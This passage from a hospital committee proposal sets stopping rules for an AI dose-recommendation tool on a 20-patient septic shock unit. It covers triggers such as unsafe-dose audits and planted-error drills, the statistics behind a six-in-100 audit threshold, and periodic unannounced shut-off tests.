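The committee should write the stopping rules before launch, because the people who chose the tool will find it easier to explain away a bad result after the hospital has spent money on it. The rules below are proposals for the 20-patient unit.

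| Trigger | Immediate action | Condition for returning to normal use |
|---|---|---|
| A recommended dose may have contributed to a death or serious injury | Stop it for the whole unit | An investigation finds the cause or rules the tool out |
| A recommendation uses another patient's data or a wrong weight | Stop it for the whole unit | The informatics team corrects the fault and traces every affected dose |
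| The software changes without notice | Stop it for the whole unit | The new version passes the old cases and a silent run |
| A monthly audit finds six or more unsafe doses in a random 100 | Stop it for the whole unit | A new silent run finds no more than 10 in 500 |
| Doctors catch fewer than 30 of 60 planted errors | Stop it for the whole unit | A repeat drill reaches 45 |
| Doctors catch 30 to 44 of 60 | Halve the agreed range | A repeat drill reaches 45 |
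| Nobody is free to review doses | Turn it off for the shift | A named reviewer is available |
| A patient no longer fits the conditions in the permissions record | Stop it for that patient | The intensivist confirms that the patient fits them again |

The limit of six is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. If the tool's true rate of unsafe doses is still 2%, an audit of 100 doses will find six or more unsafe ones by chance about once in five years. If the rate has risen to 8%, a single audit will trigger the rule about 80% of the time. But at 5% it will do so only about 40% of the time, so the problem could last for several months. Auditing 200 doses with an adjusted limit would detect it sooner, but would take about three more hours of senior staff time a month.

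The rules on harm, wrong data and unannounced changes require stopping the tool without waiting for statistical evidence. Patients in septic shock often die regardless of treatment, so some of these stops will turn out to be unnecessary, and patients will lose the tool's help in the meantime. To limit that loss, the investigators could be required to give the unit a first answer within 72 hours, even if only to explain why they need longer.

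The unit should also test shutting off the recommender. Every three months, on a night with enough staff, the intensivist could turn it off without warning the IT department and time how long doses stay on any screen.
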